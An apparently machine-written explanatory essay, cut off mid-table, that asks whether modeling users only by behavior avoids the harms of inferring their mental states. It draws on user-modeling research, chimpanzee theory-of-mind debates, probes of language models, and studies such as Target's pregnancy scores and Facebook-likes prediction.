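# Whether modeling users by their behavior avoids the harms of inferring their mental states

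## What does it mean to model a user's behavior but not their mind?

User modeling is the branch of computing that represents individual people so that software can adapt to them. Online shops, tutoring programs, music services and AI assistants all depend on it. They use behavioral traces, which are records of what a person did, such as a click, a purchase, a pause, a deletion or a choice of words. Some systems also use these traces to attribute feelings, beliefs or intentions to the person. Some designers and lawmakers see that step as the risky one and consider systems that model only behavior safer.

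Three times in a month, a shopper fills a basket at an online store, reaches the checkout, sees the delivery fee and leaves. The store's record is three log entries with times, baskets and pages. A program can generalize from this record to a pattern, "leaves when fees appear", which also applies to future visits. An analyst or a model might then infer a trait, "low income", or a mental state, "worried about money".

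Everything after the record is an inference, a conclusion that goes beyond what the person stated or what the system recorded. The pattern goes only slightly beyond the record, since it is about more events of the same kind, and her fourth visit will be evidence for or against it. "Low income" and "worried about money" refer to things the log does not contain. Neither implies the other, since a well-paid shopper may worry about money and a poor one may simply refuse to pay nine dollars to ship a book. The same three exits could also come from someone who uses the basket to find out the full price before walking to a shop in town.

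A behavior-only model predicts further behavior from records of behavior, and none of its variables or outputs is named after an emotion, belief or intention. Mental-state attribution means saying or representing that a person feels, believes, wants or intends something. The research literature has not kept the two separate. *User Modeling and User Profiling* (Purificato, Boratto and De Luca, 2024) collects published definitions of "user profile". One defines it as a set of demographic facts that represent a person's preferences, and another as a pattern of behavioral tendencies from which a system can predict the person's intentions.

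### Profiling and mind modeling

In *Mind Modeling* (2026), the computer scientist Cristina Gena proposes mind modeling as an alternative to profiling. Profiling uses correlations to infer a user's preferences, traits or intents from their behavior. Mind modeling keeps explicit, revisable hypotheses about the user's beliefs, goals, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and treats behavior as evidence for or against them. Ordinary user models often contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities used to explain or predict data. Gena distinguishes these from her hypotheses by their purpose. Engineers usually add a latent variable to improve prediction on some task, whereas a mind model's hypotheses about beliefs and emotions are meant to explain what the person did.

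Her framework, M³, runs as a loop. Raw observations at time t (speech, gaze, a hesitation) become structured evidence, Eₜ. An update rule U then revises the current hypotheses about the user, mₜ, using that evidence and the system's own internal state, sₜ:

mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, Eₜ, sₜ)

The system chooses its next action based on the hypotheses, its own state and the context, and the user's response provides new observations. Gena's example is a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. At a routine check-in, the person doesn't mention the medicine and hesitates slightly. The robot holds three hypotheses, each with a confidence value, rather than concluding "low adherence". The person may believe they have already taken the medicine, may have forgotten or be unsure, or may be avoiding the subject. The robot tentatively asks whether they have taken it today and adjusts the confidence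 values based on the answer.

Gena prefers this approach mainly because behavior is ambiguous. Hesitation can come from uncertainty, anxiety or avoidance, and a carer cannot tell which from a correlation between hesitating and skipping pills. She also expects a system with named hypotheses to explain its actions better and to stay coherent from one meeting to the next. She would still use behavioral regularities, but only as evidence.

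Gena concedes that such systems pose serious risks. They may over-interpret, intrude on privacy, place unwarranted confidence in their inferences, and influence users by acting on shaky hypotheses. She proposes that systems make their uncertainty explicit, update cautiously, and let users see and contest their assumptions. The paper is conceptual and reports no empirical validation.

Her example complicates the usual ranking of the two approaches by risk. "Low adherence" names no feeling or belief, yet it is the kind of entry that could follow a patient from file to file, whereas three competing guesses and a polite question settle nothing about the patient. Profiling in Gena's sense is also broader than behavior-only modeling, because it includes traits and intents. A store that wrote "low income" beside the shopper's name would be profiling her, even though income is not a behavior.

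### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that shows how readily behavioral input becomes statements about a mind. The General User Model, or GUM, can take in almost anything a person does on a computer, including screenshots, notifications and emails. The paper calls these inputs observations and treats them as factual records. From them, a language model writes short statements about the user, called propositions, each with a confidence score and an estimate of how quickly it will go stale. When new observations arrive, the system retrieves related propositions and revises them.

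In one of the paper's illustrations, a description of a user's behavior becomes a claim about their state of mind. Screenshots of the first author switching between a draft and a recipe video led to the proposition "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After a further proposition that the user had sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the first was revised to "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10.

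Shaikh and colleagues tested accuracy by asking participants to judge what a GUM had inferred about them. Eighteen participants each gave a GUM 200 of their emails and judged a sample of its propositions, marking 76% as correct. Five others let the system watch their screens for five days and marked 79% as correct. The propositions these five accepted included one that a participant was unhappy with their job and another that a participant "may be experiencing stress or pressure" because of unread emails and notifications. A system that observes only behavior can therefore produce claims about mental states. The accuracy of those claims is less certain, because the samples were small, the screen study recruited the researchers' acquaintances and people those acquaintances knew, and a participant's agreement is weak support for a statement about stress that would fit most people with a full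 inbox.

Researchers disagree on where behavior ends. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for the motives behind what people do. When comparing it with GUM, they classified GUM's propositions as "observations", or surface facts. In their example, GUM reported that one participant uses a particular timer website in his work sessions, while their own system concluded that his productivity tools signal an intent to work but do not always direct his behavior. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, put the boundary earlier, between facts that a chatbot extracts from a user's messages and anything it concludes from them. For example, someone who asks for help with a sick-leave email has not described her relationship with her manager, but a chatbot can plausibly infer it.

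### Four meanings of "only behavior"

A company that says its product models only behavior may be describing the product's inputs, its internal representation, its stated outputs or its uses. The claim can be true of any one of these and false of the others.

| What "only behavior" describes | What it would mean at the checkout | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The store collects clicks and page visits, with no surveys or camera images | The model may still output "worried about money" |
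| Internal representation | No variable in the model stands for worry | Staff who read the forecast may supply the worry themselves |
| Stated outputs | The model reports only "likely to leave" | A variable inside the model may track worry |
| Uses | The store uses the forecast only to decide when to show the fee | The timing may work against the shopper |

Only GUM's inputs are behavioral. A later system from some of the same researchers is harder to classify. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a model named LongNAP on a month of phone use by 20 people. LongNAP predicts actions from screenshots and descriptions of actions, so it looks behavior-only from its inputs and outputs. To make those predictions, however, it writes out its reasoning about the user and stores it for later use. The paper's illustration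 of that stored reasoning includes the line "Procrastinates heavily on paper writing and figures", which is a judgment of character.

A model's outputs alone cannot show how it produced them, and the same is true of a person's behavior. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. An onlooker cannot tell whether the person worked out what the colleague wants or opens doors out of habit. The paper also cites Maia, a chess program trained on human games, as an example of prediction without any explicit account of another mind. In positions with several sensible moves, Maia predicts the human player's choice about half the time. It is an empirical question whether training on behavior alone can still produce internal variables that track mental states.

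### Exposure, misattribution and exploitation

The harms that people fear from inferred mental states fall under three headings, and the checkout can produce all of them.

Exposure is the harm caused by correctly inferring something a person wanted to keep private. Suppose the shopper really is short of money and has told no one. The store starts showing her advertisements for small loans, and her partner, who shares the laptop, sees them.

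Misattribution is the harm done when someone stores, believes or acts on a wrong inference. Suppose a shopper earns a good salary and objects to delivery fees on principle, but the store marks her as poor and passes the label to a lender. GUM produced a milder case when it treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's interests, with fairly high confidence. The 18 chatbot users whom Monteiro and colleagues studied made much the same distinction between inferences that misrepresented them and accurate ones that they wanted hidden.

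Exploitation means using a person's predictable weaknesses to steer them against their own interests. An online store might learn that a shopper is less likely to leave if a fee appears only after she has typed in her card number, and move the fee there. The store can do this without inferring anything about her income or worries, and it makes no difference whether such an inference would be accurate.

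### The case for stopping at behavior

One argument for behavior-only models is that they make fewer claims about a user's inner life, so they have fewer to get wrong. A store that notes that a shopper "leaves when fees appear" claims nothing about her bank balance or her nerves. A comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which nine participants rated statements about themselves from −3 to +3, gives this argument some support. Participants found the statements about motives much more revealing than GUM's (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, so it is plausible but not established that interpreting motives reduces accuracy. The reported errors do look like errors of interpretation. In the same project's trial of a personal assistant, the system treated one man's cooking with friends as harmful to his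 research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad for him.

Predictions about behavior can also be checked against what the user does next, which isn't always possible for attributions of feeling. LongNAP learns by predicting what the user will do and comparing the prediction with what happens. As scored by a second language model, 17.1% of its predicted sequences agreed well with what the user did next, rising to about 26% where LongNAP was most confident. Those rates are low, but knowing them lets a designer decide how far to trust the system. The store's log offers no such check on "worried about money", because a fourth departure by the shopper would fit worry, principle and the shop in town equally well.

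Mental-state variables can be justified indirectly, by showing that they improve predictions of behavior. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reconstruct shoppers' beliefs, uncertainties and intentions from their shopping histories. When the task was to identify what a shopper values most in a purchase, a model that used behavior alone was right 65% of the time. Adding the reconstructed mental states raised that to 79%, while adding mental states guessed by a language model without the special training lowered it to 61%. The trained inferences also improved predictions of clicks on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, and the untrained ones again made predictions worse than behavior alone. These results are good evidence that mental-state variables can add useful information and that careless ones do damage. They do not show that the shoppers held the beliefs in question,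 because the training examples came from simulated shoppers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) also point out in *The Inversion Problem* that predicting what people do more accurately does not by itself reveal what they want.

The remaining argument for modeling only behavior is that the stored records do less damage if they leak or change hands. An employer who obtains a statement that someone is unhappy with their job can use it against them directly, while one who obtains a log of visits to a recruitment site has to infer the unhappiness first. The difference matters more when the label is false, since a person can dispute a log entry by entry but can hardly disprove a claim about their mood. It matters less as inferring mental states from behavior gets easier. GUM needed 200 emails and a freely available language model to write its propositions, so anyone who holds the behavioral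 records can generate the label whenever they want.

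## Does a system that learns only from behavior end up modeling mental states?

A program trained only to predict what people do may develop internal variables that track what they believe or want, because these can make prediction easier. It is much harder to show that a particular variable represents a belief and isn't just a good summary of past behavior. Psychologists faced this difficulty decades ago when they asked whether chimpanzees understand one another's minds.

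### Mind-reading and behavior-reading in chimpanzees

A low-ranking chimpanzee usually leaves food alone if a dominant one is likely to go for it. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologists Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello placed a subordinate and a dominant on opposite sides of a room and hid food in one of two cups between them. The subordinate approached the food more often when it alone had watched the hiding than when both had watched. It was also bolder when the dominant that had watched was replaced by one that had not. The subordinates seemed to consider what their rivals knew.

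Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, rejected that conclusion. They agreed that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behavior, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what another animal will do next. They called this the behavioral abstraction hypothesis. A subordinate could pass the food test by using the rule that a dominant will probably go after food it was facing when the food was hidden. A subordinate that reasoned about the dominant's knowledge would need the same rule, because it could infer that knowledge only from where the dominant had been and which way it had faced. Attributing knowledge is therefore an additional step, and the experiment gives no evidence that the animal takes it. Povinelli and Vonk argued that better controls could not help, because every cue to what another animal has seen is also a cue to what it will do.

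Povinelli and Vonk proposed a test that relies on the chimpanzee's own experience. She first plays with two buckets, and can see with the blue one over her head but not with the red one. She then meets people wearing these buckets for the first time. If she begs only from the person in the blue bucket, she cannot be applying a rule about how bucket-wearers behave, because she has never watched one. Povinelli and Vonk would accept this as strong evidence that she represents the other person as seeing her.

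Kano et al. (2019) ran a test of this type with great apes. Some apes learned at close range that a barrier was opaque, and others that a similar-looking barrier was see-through. All later watched an actor stand behind such a barrier while an object was moved. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked toward the object's old location, where someone who had missed the move would search. Dogs failed a related test in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

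The ape result is the best evidence for mind-reading that this design can offer, but it is still disputed. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, points out that an animal that has worn opaque goggles may learn only that goggle-wearers can't do things, which would let it predict their behavior correctly without any idea of seeing. The philosopher Butterfill thinks skeptics can ask for too much. An imaginary perfect behavior-reader could match any result, but it generates no testable hypotheses, so he thinks we can accept that an animal represents mental states without first ruling it out.

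User models raise the same problem as chimpanzees. Anything in a store's log that suggests a shopper is worried about money also helps predict directly that she will leave at the checkout, so a correct prediction doesn't show whether the model represents her worry. But engineers, unlike psychologists, can open the model, read its variables and change them.

### What an intervening variable adds

In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, Whiten (1996) treated mind-reading as a special kind of behavior-reading, because it has to start from observed behavior. He argued that what makes it special is the intervening variable, a single internal state that stands between many cues and many responses.

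Suppose a chimpanzee has four cues that a rival may have seen some food: the rival faced the food, no barrier blocked its view, it was there when the food was hidden, and it has since glanced back. The chimpanzee can respond by leaving the food, waiting, looking for other food or keeping quiet. Linking each of the four cues to each of the four responses takes 4 × 4 = 16 links. If all the cues instead feed one variable, "the rival has seen it", and that variable drives all the responses, the chimpanzee needs only 4 + 4 = 8 links.

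Connecting m cues to n responses takes m × n direct links, but only m + n through a middle variable. With two cues and two responses there is no saving, but with ten of each the count falls from 100 to 20. The middle variable also makes learning easier. With four responses, a fifth cue needs one new link instead of four, and it immediately affects every response, including those the animal has never made to that cue. The drawback is that every cue counts as evidence of the same thing. If the animal should respond to a backward glance by staying silent but never by waiting, the eight-link version with the middle variable could not represent the difference.

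This may not make the variable mental. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, accepts that such intermediate states are useful but doubts that Whiten has answered his question, since people might or might not call these states "mind".

The economy does have a bearing on evidence. A model with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, can fit past data more closely, but some of that fit is to noise and will not carry over to new data. Sober, in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, applies a standard correction for this, the Akaike Information Criterion:

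score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of parameters, and a higher score means better expected predictions. Sober compares two explanations of the food experiments. The first has two parameters, the probabilities that the subordinate takes the food if it believes the dominant has seen it and if it believes the dominant has not. The second has six, with one pair each for opaque barriers, transparent barriers and the dominant's presence at the hiding. The six-parameter model's penalty is larger by 4, so it scores higher only if it makes the data more than about 55 times as probable as the two-parameter model does. An explanation that includes beliefs about seeing can therefore be simpler and be expected to predict better.

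Andrews replies that a non-mental concept could unify the same cases. She proposes detection, which means responding to the presence of something, as litmus paper responds to acid. "My rival would detect me" covers both being seen and being heard, and needs no more parameters than "my rival would notice me". If she is right, counting parameters can support including a middle variable but can't show whether that variable is a mental state.

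### When the variable deserves a mental name

A store could easily have such a variable. Its program might learn that shoppers who sort by price, search for coupon codes, remove items from the basket and leave when fees appear also respond similarly to discounts, reminders and free delivery. One internal number could link those behaviors to those responses. An engineer might label it "price-sensitive", "worried about money" or "segment 14", but the label wouldn't change the program's predictions.

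Both sides of the animal debate accept that chimpanzees use categories to organize what they observe. For Andrews (2005), the question is whether some of those categories are psychological. Her later paper contrasts two standards of proof. The weaker one, which she associates with Whiten, requires only evidence that the animal uses some variable between stimulus and response. The stronger one, which she takes from the philosopher Robert Lurz, requires evidence that the animal represents the state as a mental one. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* describes Whiten's proposal as the closest thing to a test that both camps could accept. The store's program could count as modeling a mental state by Whiten's standard, even if nobody intended it to, but accurate predictions would not be enough to meet Lurz's.

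Daniel Dennett's intentional stance supports a relaxed use of mental terms. Someone who takes this stance toward a system predicts its behavior by asking what it would do if it acted rationally on certain beliefs and desires. Dennett considers it justified to attribute those beliefs and desires to the system if this method works reliably and better than the alternatives. Realists about the mind object that beliefs are meant to explain behavior, which a convenient fiction cannot do. Sober answers that idealized models can aid understanding even when everyone knows they are false, and he notes that Dennett describes his own view as "a mild and intermediate form of realism".

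A realist about mental states can ask both whether a variable in a user model represents worry and whether the shopper is in fact worried. Good predictions support the first claim more than the second. Giving the variable a neutral label such as "segment 14" does little to prevent exposure, because if its value rises and falls with her worries, someone who learns the pattern can infer them from it.

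### Reasoning backward from actions

Some researchers avoid the problem of interpreting a learned variable by naming the mental states in advance. Bayesian inverse planning, which Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum applied to beliefs and desires in 2011, begins with a model of how a roughly rational person acts on given beliefs and desires. It then runs that model in reverse:

P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d)

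The symbol a stands for the observed actions, b for beliefs and d for desires. The last term, the prior, is how probable a combination of beliefs and desires was before the person acted. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the actions would be if the person had those beliefs and desires. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities of all combinations sum to 1, is the posterior probability. In a navigation task, for example, the likelihood of a step might be proportional to exp(−β × distance left to the goal). Steps toward a café then count as evidence that the person wants to go there, and a larger β makes detours less probable.

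Gena's paper describes a medication robot with three hypotheses about a hesitant patient, an example small enough to calculate. The paper gives no numbers, so the numbers here are invented.

| Possible state of mind | Prior | Likelihood of omission with hesitation | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the pill was taken | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Has forgotten or is unsure | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
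| Is avoiding the topic | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The last column is each product divided by their sum, 0.37. After the hesitation, "believes the pill was taken" goes from the most likely reading to the least likely, but no reading reaches 50%. A robot that stored only the most likely reading would record the wrong state of mind about six times in ten, even if every number in the table were accurate.

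Seeing the same behavior again would help the robot very little. If it observed a second identical morning and treated it as independent evidence about the same state of mind, the probability of forgetting would be 0.45 and that of avoidance 0.43, because the two produce hesitation at nearly the same rate. The result also depends on likelihoods that are hard to measure. Raising the last likelihood from 0.6 to 0.8 would put avoidance ahead, by 0.39 to 0.37. The robot would learn more by asking a question, since people who have forgotten probably answer differently from those who are avoiding the topic.

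This dependence on assumptions is the main weakness of inverse planning. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone has to specify by hand how the world works and how people act in it, and that performance can suffer when real behavior doesn't match those assumptions.

### Learning to predict agents without being told what they think

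Neural networks can learn to predict future behavior from past behavior. The best-known early example is ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). It was trained on the movements of simple artificial agents in grid worlds to predict what they would do next. In a version of the false-belief test, an object moved while out of the agent's sight. ToMnet predicted that the agent would often head for the object's old location, although it had learned to predict behavior without any labels for beliefs.

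Povinelli and Vonk's objection applies here too, because a network could make that prediction by learning that agents go where they last saw an object. Doering and colleagues argue that ToMnet's internal representations may contain belief-like and desire-like information, but that nothing separates the two or guarantees that either corresponds to a particular mental state.

Statistical learning can also perform as well as a program that explicitly models minds. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe two programs for Coloured Trails, a negotiation game in which reasoning about what the other player thinks can help. The first program reasons explicitly about the other player's mind, and the second learned statistical patterns from records of human play. They performed about equally well, including in play that called for reasoning about what the other player believes about one's own beliefs.

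### A simulation in which the beliefs are known

Doering and colleagues built a simulation in which they could check a model's inferences about mental states. Simulated people walk around a campus with 24 destinations, four for each of six activities such as studying, eating and exercising. Each person has stable preferences and a list of the places they believe are open. Every place is open, so a person who thinks the gym is closed has a false belief. On each trip, the simulator picks an activity the person likes, a destination they believe is open, and then a route close to the shortest one.

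Their model, BDIBottleneck (for belief, desire and intention), is designed to infer a person's destination from part of their route. It estimates the person's desires from ten earlier trips, and their beliefs from those trips plus five recent ones. For example, someone who often went to the gym but has lately stopped may think it is closed. The "bottleneck" is that the part of the network that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current route. The researchers supplied the true beliefs and preferences during training but withheld them in testing.

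They compared it with networks that lacked some of this structure. The table gives the percentage of destinations each model identified in the hardest test, which used new people with combinations of false beliefs that had not appeared in training.

| Model | Half of the route seen | Whole route seen |
|---|---|---|
| Current route only | 27.5 | 43.8 |
| Current route and earlier trips, no mental-state labels | 28.3 | 41.5 |
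| The same, trained with mental-state labels but no bottleneck | 28.8 | 44.9 |
| BDIBottleneck | 38.0 | 55.9 |
| Bayesian inverse planning | 39.8 | 94.2 |

Inverse planning did best because it assumes that people take near-shortest routes, which is how the simulator moves them. It would not have this advantage in a real city. BDIBottleneck clearly leads the other networks in this table, but that lead is not dependable. When the researchers repeated the training with five random starting points and tested on familiar people, the labeled network without a bottleneck averaged 25.3% and BDIBottleneck 19.6%. When false beliefs were more common, the two performed about equally. Doering and colleagues therefore do not claim that explicit mental states always improve prediction. They value the bottleneck mainly because it lets a researcher change a belief or a desire and see what follows.

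The model learned desires much better than beliefs. It classified 76% of belief entries correctly, but only about one entry in seven was "closed", so always answering "open" would have scored about 86%. Its training gave extra weight to finding closures, and it did find some, whereas always answering "open" would have found none. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of its destination forecasts by less than one percentage point, while removing the desire component reduced accuracy substantially.

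The interventions followed the same pattern. The researchers replaced a person's estimated desires, halfway through a route, with those of someone set on a different activity. The predicted probability of destinations for the new activity rose by about 34 percentage points with a handmade profile that allowed only that activity, and by about 15 with an average profile drawn from the model's own estimates. Marking the person's actual destination as "believed closed" lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar people and 2.4 for new ones. The effect for familiar people became borderline significant after accounting for repeated trips by the same person.

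A stricter test compared the edited model's predictions with what a simulated person would do given the edited mental state. The model's top prediction matched the simulated action in 6% to 22% of cases, depending on the condition, and its top five predictions included that action in 33% to 47%. These rates are above chance but too low to show that the model has captured how beliefs and desires produce behavior.

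All of these checks depended on knowing the true beliefs. Real records of movement or shopping do not include them, and without them, Doering and colleagues write, a claim to infer mental states "cannot be distinguished from learning a behavioral correlate". A company therefore cannot establish that its model has discovered what users believe merely by showing that it predicts well. Nor can it conclude that the model contains nothing equivalent to a mental state just because the company never named one. For example, the network trained without mental-state labels was nearly as good as BDIBottleneck at recognizing when someone was only walking past a place they disliked. The researchers attribute this to information about preferences leaking into the network's internal representation.

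### Whether naming mental states improves prediction

The shopping simulator ShopMind is a more favorable case for modeling mental states explicitly. Hou and colleagues had already used its output to improve predictions of real clicks. On OPeRA, a collection of online shopping sessions, the simulator itself predicted the exact next action 41.2% of the time. The figure was 37.2% for Shop-R1, which learns to imitate human actions through reinforcement learning and keeps no evolving record of the shopper's mental state.

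When Hou and colleagues removed ShopMind's mental-state component, its accuracy on records from the shopping site Taobao fell from 53.6% to 13.3%. That drop probably overstates what mental states contribute. ShopMind ranks possible actions partly by how well they fit the shopper's supposed beliefs and intentions, so removing those also disables much of its ability to choose. Its four-point lead over Shop-R1 is a fairer measure, though ShopMind also simulates the consequences of each action and uses a separate model trained on real behavior to reject implausible ones.

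Inferring mental states does not by itself make a system's predictions accurate. IToM, another system in the comparison, also infers what users have in mind, yet it identified only 6.2% of next actions on OPeRA, against 6.1% for a language model with no special training. On a second dataset, ShopCART, ShopMind did much worse than AlignUSER at predicting when shoppers would leave, even though ShopMind has the richer account of the shopper's mind. It scored 27 against AlignUSER's 59 on a 100-point measure that penalizes both missed exits and false alarms.

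### User attributes inside language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, which is a record of human behavior. To study what a model has learned about users, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on a version of Meta's Llama 2. The probes could estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activity during a conversation. When the researchers shifted that activity in the direction associated with a different kind of user, the model's answers changed accordingly.

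The result shows that a system can hold information about a person that is not stated in its inputs or outputs. It does not show that the model represents what a user feels or believes, because these attributes are traits and circumstances. If the shopper had asked such a model for help with a delivery fee, it might have estimated her income without mentioning it.

The estimate can also be wrong and resist correction. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Vera Neplenbroek, Arianna Bisazza and Raquel Fernández tested language models on artificial conversations that contained stereotypical hints about the user. The models inferred demographic attributes from the hints, and for several groups the inference persisted after the user had explicitly stated a different identity. The researchers could largely correct this by using a probe to push the model's internal representation toward what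 the user had said. Because the error is in the internal representation, a user who saw only the model's answers might never discover it.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), where probes recovered linguistic properties that the networks did not need for their task. Shifting the internal activity, as Chen and colleagues did, gives better evidence because it shows that the representation can affect the answers. But a large artificial shift may produce effects that the model's ordinary activity does not. A useful additional test is to remove or scramble the information and see whether the answers change.

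Doering and colleagues ran that kind of check on their belief component. The estimates contained information about which places people thought were closed, but shuffling them barely changed the predicted destinations. When the researchers trained the model on people with more false beliefs, the effect grew about sixfold but remained small. A network may therefore carry information about mental states that it hardly uses in one setting but relies on more in another.

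If a probe can read information about a person from a model's internal activity, anyone with access to that activity could extract it, even if the model ignores it. Information that the model uses can change how it treats the person, whether or not anyone ever reads it. Probes for feelings and beliefs face another obstacle because they need training examples with known answers. Chen and colleagues used conversations in which language models played users with assigned attributes. A probe for worry trained this way would learn how a language model portrays worried people, and its accuracy on real users would remain unknown until someone found an independent way to establish how they felt.

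## What do people's choices and wording reveal about them?

Researchers can score a program's guesses about people's age, sex, religion or country against what those people report, whereas past feelings are hard to verify. These scores matter for behavior-only models because a program can expose a pregnancy or a religion without any variable for emotion or belief.

### The Target pregnancy story

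In February 2012, Charles Duhigg reported in *The New York Times Magazine* that the US retailer Target estimated which of its customers were pregnant. Andrew Pole, a statistician at the company, studied the purchases of women who had given their due dates on Target's baby-shower registry. He looked at what they bought at each stage of pregnancy. Many had switched to unscented lotion, for example, or started buying calcium, magnesium and zinc supplements. Target used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and an estimated due date, which it used to time its coupons. The method required purchase records and some known due dates, but no information about what customers thought or felt.

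In the article's best-known anecdote, a man complained to a store near Minneapolis that it was sending coupons for baby clothes to his daughter, who was still in high school. He later apologized after learning she was pregnant. Duhigg got the story from an unnamed employee and did not name the father or daughter.

Even if true, the anecdote would be weak evidence of how well the method worked. Tim Harford pointed out in the *Financial Times* in 2014 that readers did not hear about the women who received the coupons but were not pregnant. A store that mailed baby coupons to young women at random would also reach some pregnant ones. Pole's approach uses ordinary statistics and is quite believable, but Target never published its error rates.

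Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) warn in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* that the retailer's pregnancy predictions could endanger a woman whose family does not accept pregnancy outside marriage. A flood of maternity vouchers could expose her pregnancy or falsely attribute one to her, and she may be in the same danger either way.

### Facebook likes and the meaning of "88%"

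Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel also measured how much Facebook likes reveal about people, using the likes of 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their profiles through an app called myPersonality. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 likes, then condensed the columns into 100 components, which are weighted combinations of likes that tend to occur together. They used regression models to predict each trait from these components and tested the models on users left out of the fitting.

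The scores were 0.95 for telling apart African Americans and white Americans, 0.93 for men and women, 0.88 for gay and straight men, 0.85 for Democrats and Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians and Muslims. Whether a user's parents had separated before the user turned 21 was barely detectable, at 0.60.

All these figures are areas under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots a classifier's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cutoff, but the area has a simpler meaning:

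AUC = P(a random gay man gets a higher score than a random straight man)

Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The task is easier than it sounds, because the model only has to rank pairs of men in which exactly one is gay.

Accounts of the study often misreport the AUC as accuracy. The University of Cambridge press release called the models "88% accurate for determining male sexuality", and *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a scholarly review, says they predicted sexuality, ethnicity and politics "in more than 80% of the cases". The mistake is understandable because Kosinski and colleagues define the measure correctly but also write that the model got 88% "of cases" right.

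Accuracy and AUC can differ greatly when a trait is rare. The researchers labeled 4.3% of the men homosexual, based on whom their profiles said they were interested in. A program that labeled every man straight would be 95.7% accurate but have an AUC of 0.5.

Suppose someone applies a model with an AUC of 0.88 to 10,000 such men, 430 of them gay. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff midway between the averages classifies about 80% of each group correctly. The model then flags about 340 gay men and about 1,940 straight ones, so only 15% of the flagged men are gay. That is still more than three times the base rate, which could be enough for an advertiser or a hostile government. A stricter cutoff would raise the percentage but miss more gay men.

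People gain little protection by not liking pages that openly reveal a trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labeled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weak evidence from popular likes, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. Some useful likes had no obvious connection to the trait, such as curly fries, which were among the best predictors of high intelligence.

*Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their likes and status updates. The correlation between predicted and actual income reached 0.43, which means the predictions accounted for about 18% of the variation in income (0.43 squared). A store that inferred "low income" this way would do better than chance but still be wrong about many shoppers.

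### From Reddit comments to chat histories

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of users with known traits to train their models. A language model doesn't need such data, because it has already learned many associations between wording and people. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models people's Reddit comments and asked about the writers. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 names the city.

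Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 520 Reddit profiles and eight personal attributes, including age, income and birthplace, and its first guess was right 84.6% of the time. People had produced the reference answers by reading and annotating the profiles by hand, so the test favored traits that a patient human reader could also find. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, accordingly treats this as an existing risk that language models speed up. Staab and colleagues also found that anonymizing the text gave little protection.

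People write to chatbots more privately than they post on Reddit. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their age, gender and country. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the typical user had revealed some within the first 14% of their history. About one in nine of those messages concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood. A system that takes in only what users type can therefore still receive plain statements about how they feel. The count may be too high, because Zaman and Garimella instructed the labeling model to assume that whatever users asked about concerned themselves.

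For the main experiment, Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, to find and remove messages in which users described their own demographics, such as "I am a single mom of two". They also dropped the users with the fewest messages, which left 1,057 people.

The researchers then used Llama to predict each user's gender, country and age bracket (18–24, 25–34, 35–44 or 45 and over) from what was left of their history. The model generated two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer. The researchers did this 20 times per user and trait, starting with the first 5% of the messages and adding another 5% each time.

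The researchers compared Llama, which they had not trained on these users, with two simpler methods. One always guesses the most common group. The other, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, and they trained it on the users' vocabulary, punctuation, topics and sentiment. The table gives weighted F1 scores for the full histories.

| Trait | Most common group | XGBoost | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
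| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
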